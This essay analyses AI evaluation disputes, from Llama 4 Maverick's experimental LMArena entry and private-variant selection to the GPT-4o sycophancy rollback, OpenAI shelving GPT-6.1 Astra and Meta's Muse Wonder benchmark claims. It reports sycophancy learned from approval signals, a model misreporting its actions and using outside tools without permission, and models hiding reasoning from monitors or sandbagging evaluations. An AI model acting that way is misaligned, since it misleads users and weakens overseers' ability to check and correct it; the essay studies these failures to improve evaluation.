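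In the announcement, Meta also claimed a best-in-class ratio of performance to cost for Maverick, citing a rating of 1,417 on LMArena. Meta disclosed in the same sentence that an "experimental chat version" had earned the rating. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the score put Maverick above GPT-4o and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that testers then noticed that the version in the arena was not the one Meta had released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that several testers found large differences between the model on LMArena and the model elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt.

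LMArena responded on April 8 in a statement that Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced on his blog. Its operators released more than 2,000 contests for public inspection. They wrote that the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", had been customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta had not explained this clearly enough. They promised to update their rules and added the downloadable version to the arena. The Decoder found that version in 32nd place on April 12, and it was 35th later that month.

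### Meta's replies

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained the models on test sets. He attributed their uneven quality to the services hosting them, which needed several days to get their software working properly. Faulty hosting can lower a model's scores, but the released version had not risen on the leaderboard by late April, so early hosting problems are unlikely to be the main reason for its rank.

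A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that Meta experiments with "all types of custom variants", and that the unreleased version was optimised for chat and also did well on LMArena. All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance* repeats the statement.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, went further in Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview from late April. He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. He argued that leaderboards often test things that ordinary people do not do in Meta's products, and that optimising for them too much had led the company astray. He said Meta's own benchmark was "user value in Meta AI", its assistant. When Patel objected that nobody could compare other companies' models that way, Zuckerberg replied that Meta might be able to run them in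 its product. He gave no figures. The argument suited Meta, whose model had just dropped thirty places, but a leaderboard and a consumer product do involve different mixes of tasks.

### Two models under one name

The leaderboard entry's full name ended in "Experimental", which was enough to cast doubt on whether everyone had tested the same model. Before the two versions became known, anyone who assumed there was only one could easily have invented an explanation for the conflicting results. Maverick's second place and good benchmark results seemed to show that voters and benchmarks agreed about it. The disappointment of people who downloaded it could then have suggested that arena voters have unusual tastes, or that the downloaders were using it for harder work.

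The table separates the results by version. The Artificial Analysis index is a composite of seven standard tests run by an independent company.

| Evaluation | Version of Maverick | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own benchmarks | Released | 80.5 on MMLU-Pro, 69.8 on GPQA Diamond |
| Artificial Analysis index | Released | 49, later revised to 50 |
| LMArena, early April | Experimental | 1,417, 2nd place |
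| LMArena with style control | Experimental | 5th place |
| LMArena, April 12 | Released | 32nd place |

The results for the released version still conflict somewhat. The index placed Maverick ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek's V3 0324. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks Maverick 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release. Neither rank is directly comparable with Maverick's 32nd place on LMArena, because the lists contain different models, but voters seem to have liked Maverick less than the benchmarks would suggest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fared similarly, ranking below older Qwen 2.5 models on LMArena.

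Artificial Analysis revised Maverick's score from 49 to 50 because it began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", which it had been rejecting. The same change raised Scout's score from 36 to 43, so the original rule had lowered Scout's score far more than Maverick's.

Maverick's results on long documents also varied by benchmark. Meta reported scores of 50.8 and 46.7 on the full-book version of MTOB, which tests translation into and out of a little-documented language with the help of a book about it. Fiction.live's benchmark uses questions about long stories, where a model has to follow changes over time and keep track of which character knows what. With 120,000 tokens of text, Maverick answered 28.1% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. Both benchmarks' results may be right, because looking things up in a long book and following a long plot are different skills.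 The Fiction.live result would be more useful to a buyer who needs a model to read case files or novels.

### How much of the gap is presentation

In the contests that LMArena released, the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. With style control applied, it fell from second place to fifth, and its rating fell from 1,417 to 1,307. The adjustment changes every model's rating at once and only the gaps between models are meaningful, so the 110-point drop does not measure the effect of style.

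LMArena defined a model's rank as one plus the number of models that were statistically better, according to *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024). The experimental Maverick ranked second without the adjustment because one model was statistically better, and fifth with it because four were.

Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered the experimental version by only three places, which suggests that these two factors don't explain the whole gap between it and the released version. Some of the rest may come from features of style that the adjustment does not cover, such as emoticons and a chatty tone. The experimental version may also have given more useful answers to the kind of question that visitors ask. The comparison is rough, because LMArena did not yet apply style control by default and the released version's 32nd place probably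 comes from the unadjusted ranking. Ranking both versions with style control would show more clearly how much of the gap remains.

Meta did not publish its training recipe for the experimental version, but an experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what tuning for an arena can do. The researchers trained versions of a model on the same budget, varying the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from 0 to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The arena data helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that the result does not establish a gain with human voters, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. That objection is fair. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the arena, but a correlation across existing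 models need not hold for a model trained on arena data.

### Choosing the best of several private entries

A developer can also climb a leaderboard without tuning a model, by publishing only the best of several private entries. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including models' replies about their own identity, to find out who was behind the anonymous entries. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all from the month before the Llama 4 release. They also attributed 16 on the image leaderboard to Meta, for a total of 43. They found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

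Suppose that N variants are equally good and that each measured rating contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The highest rating then goes to the variant with the largest error. The largest of N standard normal errors lies below x only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its average is therefore

c_N = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

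where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all x. This gives 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of ten equally good variants thus scores on average about 1.54 standard errors above its true level.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena's leaderboard twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score's 95% interval extended about 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of ten copies would gain about 17 points from luck alone. Arena replied that the two intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since the difference is only about 1.1 times its own standard error, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that noise.

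The two sides disagree mainly about how much testing many variants helps. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200 and found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports the lower figure if the variants are equally good. After 3,000 evenly matched contests, the standard error of a rating is (400/ln 10)/√(3,000 × 0.25), or about 6.3 points. The best of 50 variants is expected to score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. For 27 variants the expected gain is about 13 points, which would raise the expected vote share against an equal opponent from 50% to 52%. At the spacing around the two Aya copies, 13 points correspond to three or four places, so luck of this kind could not plausibly account for a difference of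 thirty places.

However, the variants in the simulation differed in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in defence of the leaderboard, argues that the size of the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers put in. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the best measured score is on average c_N√(σ² + τ²) above the family's mean, and luck accounts for only σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that gain. A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies a combined standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck would contribute only about 3 of the 50 points, and the other 47 would reflect real voter preference.

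Arena regards this as a benefit of private testing, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the published score then describes the variant voters liked best out of perhaps dozens, while a developer with a single entry has no such choice. A second test, with two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, suggests that the choice can matter. Both were finalists by the developer's internal measures, yet they scored 1,097 and 1,059 on the leaderboard, with nine models in between. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is probably not all noise. Repeatedly picking the variant that voters prefer is also a way of tuning for their taste, even if no votes are used in training.

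It is unknown how much any of this helped Maverick. LMArena confirmed that it had helped Meta with testing before the Llama 4 release, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. But Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' scores, so they could show that Meta had the opportunity to select among variants but not how much it gained. Both sides also had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its main product. LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January.

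### Arena's rules in late 2026

LMArena's first policy revision after the dispute did little about the problem that Maverick had exposed. The policy of May 27, 2025 limited the leaderboard to publicly available models, which LMArena (2025) described as its existing practice, but did not require developers to confirm that the tested and released versions were the same. It explicitly allowed developers to test several private variants. If a developer tested more than ten in parallel, the published score would be considered "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had been cast.

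The rules in force in late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, are stricter about whether the ranked model matches the released one. Arena can list a model if its weights, its API or a service running it is open to the public worldwide. Arena also accepts a model shortly before release if the developer publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version. The experimental Maverick could not keep its place under these rules. Meta could still tune a model for arena voters and have it ranked, as long as it released that model.

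Developers may still test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Arena gives them the results privately and then takes the variants down. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every private score and capping the number of variants, for example at three at a time, but Arena adopted neither proposal. It does mark the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

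New votes reduce the effect of luck, because the chosen variant is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. If Arena pools m earlier votes with f new ones, roughly m/(m + f) of the original error remains. With 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, a 13-point advantage from luck would shrink to about 8 points. If Arena discarded the private votes, that advantage would disappear. New votes do not remove the part of the gain that comes from having more variants to choose from and picking one that voters really prefer.

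The rules are less clear about system prompts, which can change a model's style without changing its weights. An earlier text, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt. The October version omits the sentence allowing this but does not forbid the practice.

Arena has also made its labels more specific. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Arena renamed "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat" in December 2025 to identify the variant, and that some later entries include the reasoning setting or the harness, as in "gpt-5.5-xhigh (codex-harness)". Even an exact name may not show which votes a score is based on. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, so its scores from June and mid-July are based on different votes.

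## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good test scores, satisfied trial users and a withdrawal

In April 2025, the same month that Meta had to explain its two versions of Maverick, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update did well on OpenAI's internal benchmarks, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. OpenAI then released it to everyone but began withdrawing it within four days because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Nothing suggests a mix-up of versions in this case.

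### OpenAI's review steps

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes how the company reviewed ChatGPT updates at the time. The last column of the table gives the results for the April update.

| Review step | What it measured | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
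| Hands-on expert testing | Whether the model feels helpful and respectful in use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

The offline evaluations are internal benchmarks that OpenAI uses to estimate how useful a model will be. The expert testers spend a lot of time talking to the model. They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and they rely partly on taste. OpenAI informally calls their work "vibe checks".

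Only some of these results could stop a launch. The safety evaluations could, but they mainly covered attempts to misuse the model, and seeking reassurance about a bad decision isn't misuse. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a release. It ran the A/B test last, with a small number of users.

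OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had research projects on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. But none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

### From launch to withdrawal

Before the launch, OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' doubts justified holding back an update that had scored well and satisfied trial users. The experts had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update and later called the decision "the wrong call".

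The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

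OpenAI wrote that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company reported in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even rare harmful replies could reach many of them.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. He argues that researchers naturally trust measurements over a gut feeling, and that having many measurements can make them seem complete. He also suggests that the updated model may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the trial users may have been right about most of their conversations, and OpenAI withdrew the update because of how much weight it gave to the rest.

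OpenAI did not publish how large the A/B test was, how strongly users preferred the update or how many experts had doubts. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company overrode a weak warning for a large, clear gain or for a small one.

### Thumbs-up clicks as a training signal

OpenAI trains a chat model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights matter because a high score on one signal can offset a low score on another.

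The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering answer. The main signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are

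frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher once w, the weight on signals that favour agreement, exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Suppose that two changes each move 20% of the total weight from the main signal to those signals. The frank answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, w is 40% and the flattering answer scores higher. This would fit OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial by itself and that the combination may have made the model sycophantic.

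Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' clicks and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit it. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Lambert also cites John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who observed that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. Someone who has just described their own plan has more reason to prefer praise than a stranger reading the same exchange.

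The A/B test had the same weakness as the training signal because it measured clicks, preferences and usage among people judging answers to their own prompts. If training had taught the model to win approval by agreeing with users, that behaviour would tend to appear as an improvement in the test. The test could still have detected many other faults, such as rude or useless replies.

Users may also approve of an answer that doesn't benefit them. For example, a user who asks whether to resign after an argument may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls resigning brave, then regret the decision a month later. The data would still count that answer as a success. OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Arena voters also tend to prefer long answers, and even developers can misjudge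 how much time an assistant saves them.

Average approval can rise even when the users who are harmed object. Suppose approval rises by 3 percentage points in 98% of conversations and falls by 20 points in the 2% where someone needed to hear disagreement. Overall approval still rises by 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 20, or about 2.5 points. OpenAI would have had to look at those conversations separately to see the drop, and it acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked signals detailed enough to show how sycophantic the model was.

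### Two favourable results with the same blind spot

When a model already has good benchmark scores, satisfied trial users strengthen the case for releasing it only to the extent that the trial could have revealed faults the benchmarks missed.

Suppose each of two evaluations misses 30% of serious faults. Together they miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same faults, in which case the second evaluation adds no protection. OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B test presumably shared some misses but not all, since an A/B test can reveal problems that a fixed set of questions does not, such as a tone that people dislike. But both missed sycophancy. The offline evaluations had no test for it, and the A/B test measured approval, which sycophancy can increase.

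Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much the two results should have changed OpenAI's confidence that the update was not sycophantic. The numbers here are also invented. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that an update is seriously sycophantic, so the odds are 4 to 1 that it is fine. If an evaluation is sensitive to sycophancy, a good update might pass 90% of the time and a sycophantic one 30%. Each pass then multiplies the odds by 90/30 = 3, so two independent passes raise them to 36 to 1 and reduce the chance of sycophancy to about 3%.

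If a sycophantic update is as likely as a good one to pass the offline evaluations, passing them leaves the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of a good update. If trial users like sycophantic updates slightly more, so that 95% of them pass the A/B test compared with 90% of good ones, passing that test raises the chance of sycophancy from 20% to about 21%.

If expert testers feel that something is off with 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of good ones, their warning multiplies the odds that the update is fine by 20/60, and the chance of sycophancy rises to about 44%. Even a vague, subjective warning can count for more than two good scores if it comes from the only check that responds to the fault.

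Testers' warnings carry little information if they feel that something is off with almost every update, so this case doesn't show that companies should always believe them. To judge how informative the April 2025 warning was, we would need to know how often OpenAI's testers had raised similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out well.

### The criticism that A/B tests favour keeping users

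Critics of A/B testing also worry about its effect over many updates. Consumer software companies commonly use these tests to see whether a change keeps people using the product. If an AI company releases only the updates that improve retention, it will gradually select for whatever brings users back, whether or not it helps them. That could include agreeing with users, ending each answer with an offer to continue, or hiding uncertainty that might lead users to try a competitor.

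This kind of selection can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose each proposed update affects retention in two ways, by changing how helpful the model is and how hard it is to stop using. Assume the two effects are independent and normally distributed around zero, with the same standard deviation, and that the company measures only their sum. If it accepts every update with a positive sum, the average accepted update improves retention by 2/√π, or about 1.13, standard deviations of one effect. Half of that gain, about 0.56 standard deviations, comes from the model being more helpful and half from it being harder to stop using, but the company can't separate the two using the test result.

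It is unclear how strong this pressure is in practice. A decision to accept or reject an update gives at most one bit of information, so a few A/B tests a year shape a model far less than training on millions of clicks. The pressure grows if a company tests many small changes. In September 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software. The purchase suggests that OpenAI planned to rely more on such tests.

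Lambert rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose to keep people hooked. He calls the episode a simple training and evaluation error, and says that for the leading people he has talked to who train model behaviour at AI companies, retention "isn't remotely on their radar". That is decent evidence of what those staff intend, but weaker evidence of what happens when a company chooses updates by usage figures, which another team may be doing. OpenAI listed usage patterns among its A/B metrics but did not say how much weight it gave them.

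Testing for the behaviours themselves would settle the matter more directly. An evaluator could check whether a model recommends a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature free, or keeps prompting a user whose question it has already answered, and whether these behaviours increase with each accepted update.

### OpenAI's promised changes

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only indirect or subjective and the A/B results were good. Under that policy, the testers' doubts in April could have stopped the update.

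The company also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments. For some releases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model early and comment on it. Volunteers can explain a problem in a comment, which they can't do with a click, but people who are keen to try new models may not notice the same problems as someone who turns to ChatGPT in distress.

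Personalisation causes some of the remaining difficulty. ChatGPT can remember facts about its users, and OpenAI found that this memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a general increase. Lambert points out that testing such features requires inventing users with different histories, and that no set of invented users could cover everyone.

OpenAI also said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that people later regret. But if the company measured long-term satisfaction by whether people kept coming back, it would face the retention problem again.

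### The demand for GPT-4o's return

The opposite conflict arose in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. GPT-5 did better on the company's benchmarks, and OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke sycophancy had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. But some users protested and asked for GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

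These users wanted the more balanced GPT-4o that had replaced the update OpenAI withdrew in April. By OpenAI's own figures, that model was still more sycophantic than GPT-5. When it announced GPT-5, the company acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction.

Some of the preference for GPT-4o probably did reflect quality. Users said that it was warmer and better for creative work, and a writer who wants a lively partner may reasonably prefer a model with lower maths scores. Others had built prompts and routines around GPT-4o that worked less well with GPT-5. On GPT-5's first day, a fault in the system that chose between its faster and slower versions also made it seem less capable than it was.

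Some of the reaction to losing GPT-4o came from attachment, and people described it as losing a friend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work had been a mistake.

A blind trial could partly separate the two explanations. Researchers could show former GPT-4o users unlabelled answers from both models to new questions. If the users still chose GPT-4o, they would be responding to something in the answers; if not, familiarity or loyalty would better explain their original preference. The explanations would still overlap, because users may have become attached to a warm tone that they can recognise without a label. To find out whether the warmth was good for them, researchers would have to assign people to one model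 or the other for several weeks and then ask about more than enjoyment, for example whether they regretted decisions they had discussed with the model.

The protest is also weak evidence of what the average user thought, because satisfied or indifferent people rarely campaign. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure somewhat understates the model's appeal, because most users had no paid subscription and could not choose it. Since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% was still hundreds of thousands of people.

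### GPT-6.1 Astra and tests used as a veto

By September 2026 OpenAI was willing to cancel a release because of the model's behaviour. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report of September 28, describes the new model as more capable than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it). It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

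Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Trial users might well have liked GPT-6.1 Astra. An assistant that finishes a job without interrupting is pleasant to use, and a user who believes its false claim to have checked everything has no reason to click thumbs-down. As with sycophancy, the fault itself could have raised approval.

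Companies can combine test results in two ways. If they average them, they release a model when

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ T

where each s is a test score, each w is its weight and T is the required total. A low score on one test can then be offset by high scores on others. If they use test j as a veto, they also require sⱼ ≥ tⱼ, where tⱼ is a minimum for that test alone. No gain elsewhere can make up for falling below it.

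In this invented example, the three scores have equal weight and the minimum for honesty is 65.

| Model (invented) | Capability | User approval | Honesty | Average | Passes the honesty veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80 | 75 | 70 | 75 | Yes |
| New | 90 | 85 | 56 | 77 | No |

A company that goes by the average would release the new model, while one that uses the veto would keep the current one. OpenAI doesn't seem to have computed an average in April 2025, but it let good results outweigh the experts' doubts, which had much the same effect. An average makes sense when one quality can make up for another, as when greater speed compensates for slightly less polish. It makes less sense for honesty, because a more capable agent that misreports its actions can do more damage before anyone notices.

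OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or the threshold it missed, so it is unclear how strictly the decision followed a fixed rule. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the rule was that a new model must not be worse than the last one, GPT-6.1 Astra had to meet a higher standard than it would have a month earlier.

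OpenAI may still release a model that has become worse in some respect, so it has to decide which faults other strengths can offset. The same overview says that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it could better control its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI released it anyway, citing its better alignment results and additional monitoring.

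Vetoes also block acceptable models by mistake. If each of k independent veto tests wrongly fails an acceptable model 5% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. That is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and above 99% for a hundred, so a company could not sensibly treat each of the hundreds of signals Lambert describes as a veto. It has to reserve vetoes for a few serious faults and make the tests for them accurate.

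Repeated attempts can also weaken a veto by letting an unsafe model through. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing a noisy test. If a developer submits five similar versions, each with an independent 30% chance, at least one will pass 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A developer who enters many private variants on a leaderboard benefits from the same kind of luck. Retesting the version that passes on new items would reduce this effect.

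A veto also depends on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform in evaluations, could do so without its monitors detecting it. The company has not reported that the model does this unprompted, but a pass is weaker evidence when a model has this ability.

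## Meta's Muse Wonder in autumn 2026: the developer's claims, an independent index and user numbers

On October 12, 2026, two weeks after news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Meta released Muse Wonder, a model for AI agents. Meta's announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), claims state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agent tasks, such as planning an event or handling an insurance claim. The company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index also covered Llama 4 Maverick, gave Muse Wonder a score of 44, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On October 21, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

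Comparing the model names and dates resolves much of the apparent conflict between Meta's strong claims, the mediocre index score and the high user numbers, which seem at first to describe one model.

### Meta's fourteen comparisons

Meta released two models, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Developers can build Muse Wonder into their own software through Meta's API. Muse Wonder Full is available only in Muse Code, Meta's coding agent, on plans that start at $50 a month. API users who choose the highest reasoning setting still get Muse Wonder.

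PyTorchKR's *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, counts 14 rows in Meta's results table: nine for agent tasks, four for coding and one for the Artificial Analysis index. Meta compared two Wonder models, Full and the API model, with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. One of the Wonder models came first in seven rows and Opus 5.5 in six. The API model beat all three rivals in only four. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article from an automated news site, counts eight rows in which Full beat Opus 5.5 and five in which the API model did. "State of the art" was a fair description of some rows, mostly for Full, which developers could not get through the API.

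One of Meta's clearest leads was on MemoryBench, its internal benchmark, where Muse Wonder scored 85.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 81.5. Meta did not disclose how many questions MemoryBench contains. With 500 questions, and if the two scores are independent, the 4.1-point lead would be about 1.75 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold for significance. With 2,000 questions, it would be 3.5 standard errors. The lead on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, depends on whose figures one uses. Meta reported 57.5 for Full, but PyTorchKR found 53.1 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, only 1.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5.

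Meta tested Full at maximum reasoning effort, as it had an earlier model. In that earlier evaluation, described in Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, it also ran rivals at their highest settings and generally reported the better of their published score and its own reproduction. Reporting the better score is generous to the rivals, but testing at the highest settings measures how good each model can be when cost and waiting time don't matter.

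### How 56 became 44

Meta's table already contained a good result from Artificial Analysis. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Full scored 56 on the index at launch, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and behind only Opus 5.5, which scored 58. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

The API model's score of 44 comes from a newer version of the index. On October 27 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, with harder tests and new weights. GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so Full can have scored at most 50. Astra, which had been behind Full two weeks earlier, was now ahead, although neither model had changed. Of the 12 points between Full's earlier 56 and the API model's 44, at least six come from the revision of the index and at most six from the difference between Meta's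 two models.

Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, four weeks after Meta's claim. Its score of 65 matters to someone choosing a model today, but it is not evidence that the claim was wrong in October.

Older scores are even less comparable. Muse Spark 1.3, a weaker model than Wonder, scored 62 points in early September (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). Two days later Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, because the best models were close to the maximum score, and added harder tasks. Even changing the grader can affect scores. In August Artificial Analysis (2026) updated one test and replaced the AI models that mark three others. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

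### How the index turns nine tests into one number

The current version, 5.0.1, combines nine tests in four categories of equal weight: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The table lists the weights that Artificial Analysis publishes, with scores for two low-cost models, Muse Ember from Meta (released by November 9) and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) puts both at 36 points overall.

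| Test | Task | Weight | Muse Ember | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | 51.1 | 53.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | 68.1 | – |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 27.2 | 34.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on the command line | 10% | 40.9 | 32.8 |
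| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | – | 20 |
| CritPt v2 | Research-level physics | 10% | – | – |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual recall | 10% | 21.1 | 34.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Declining instead of guessing wrongly | 5% | 82.6 | about 65 |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert exam questions | 10% | – | – |

Artificial Analysis first runs each model through the tests. It uses its own harness, Stirrup, for several of the agent tasks. On AA-Briefcase, Stirrup gives the model a sealed computer without internet access and up to 500 turns per task. Scores depend heavily on the reasoning setting. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, so an index entry applies to a model at one setting.

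The benchmarks also differ in how they are scored. On Terminal-Bench, a task counts only if the model's work passes every test. On FrontierCode, failing any blocking check gives a score of zero. Artificial Analysis grades AA-Briefcase partly against a checklist and partly by having AI judges compare two models' work. It combines the results into an Elo rating, which is much like the Bradley–Terry ratings on Arena.

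A rating of 1,521 cannot be averaged with a percentage, so Artificial Analysis rescales it:

scaled score = (Elo − 500) / 2,000, limited to between 0 and 1

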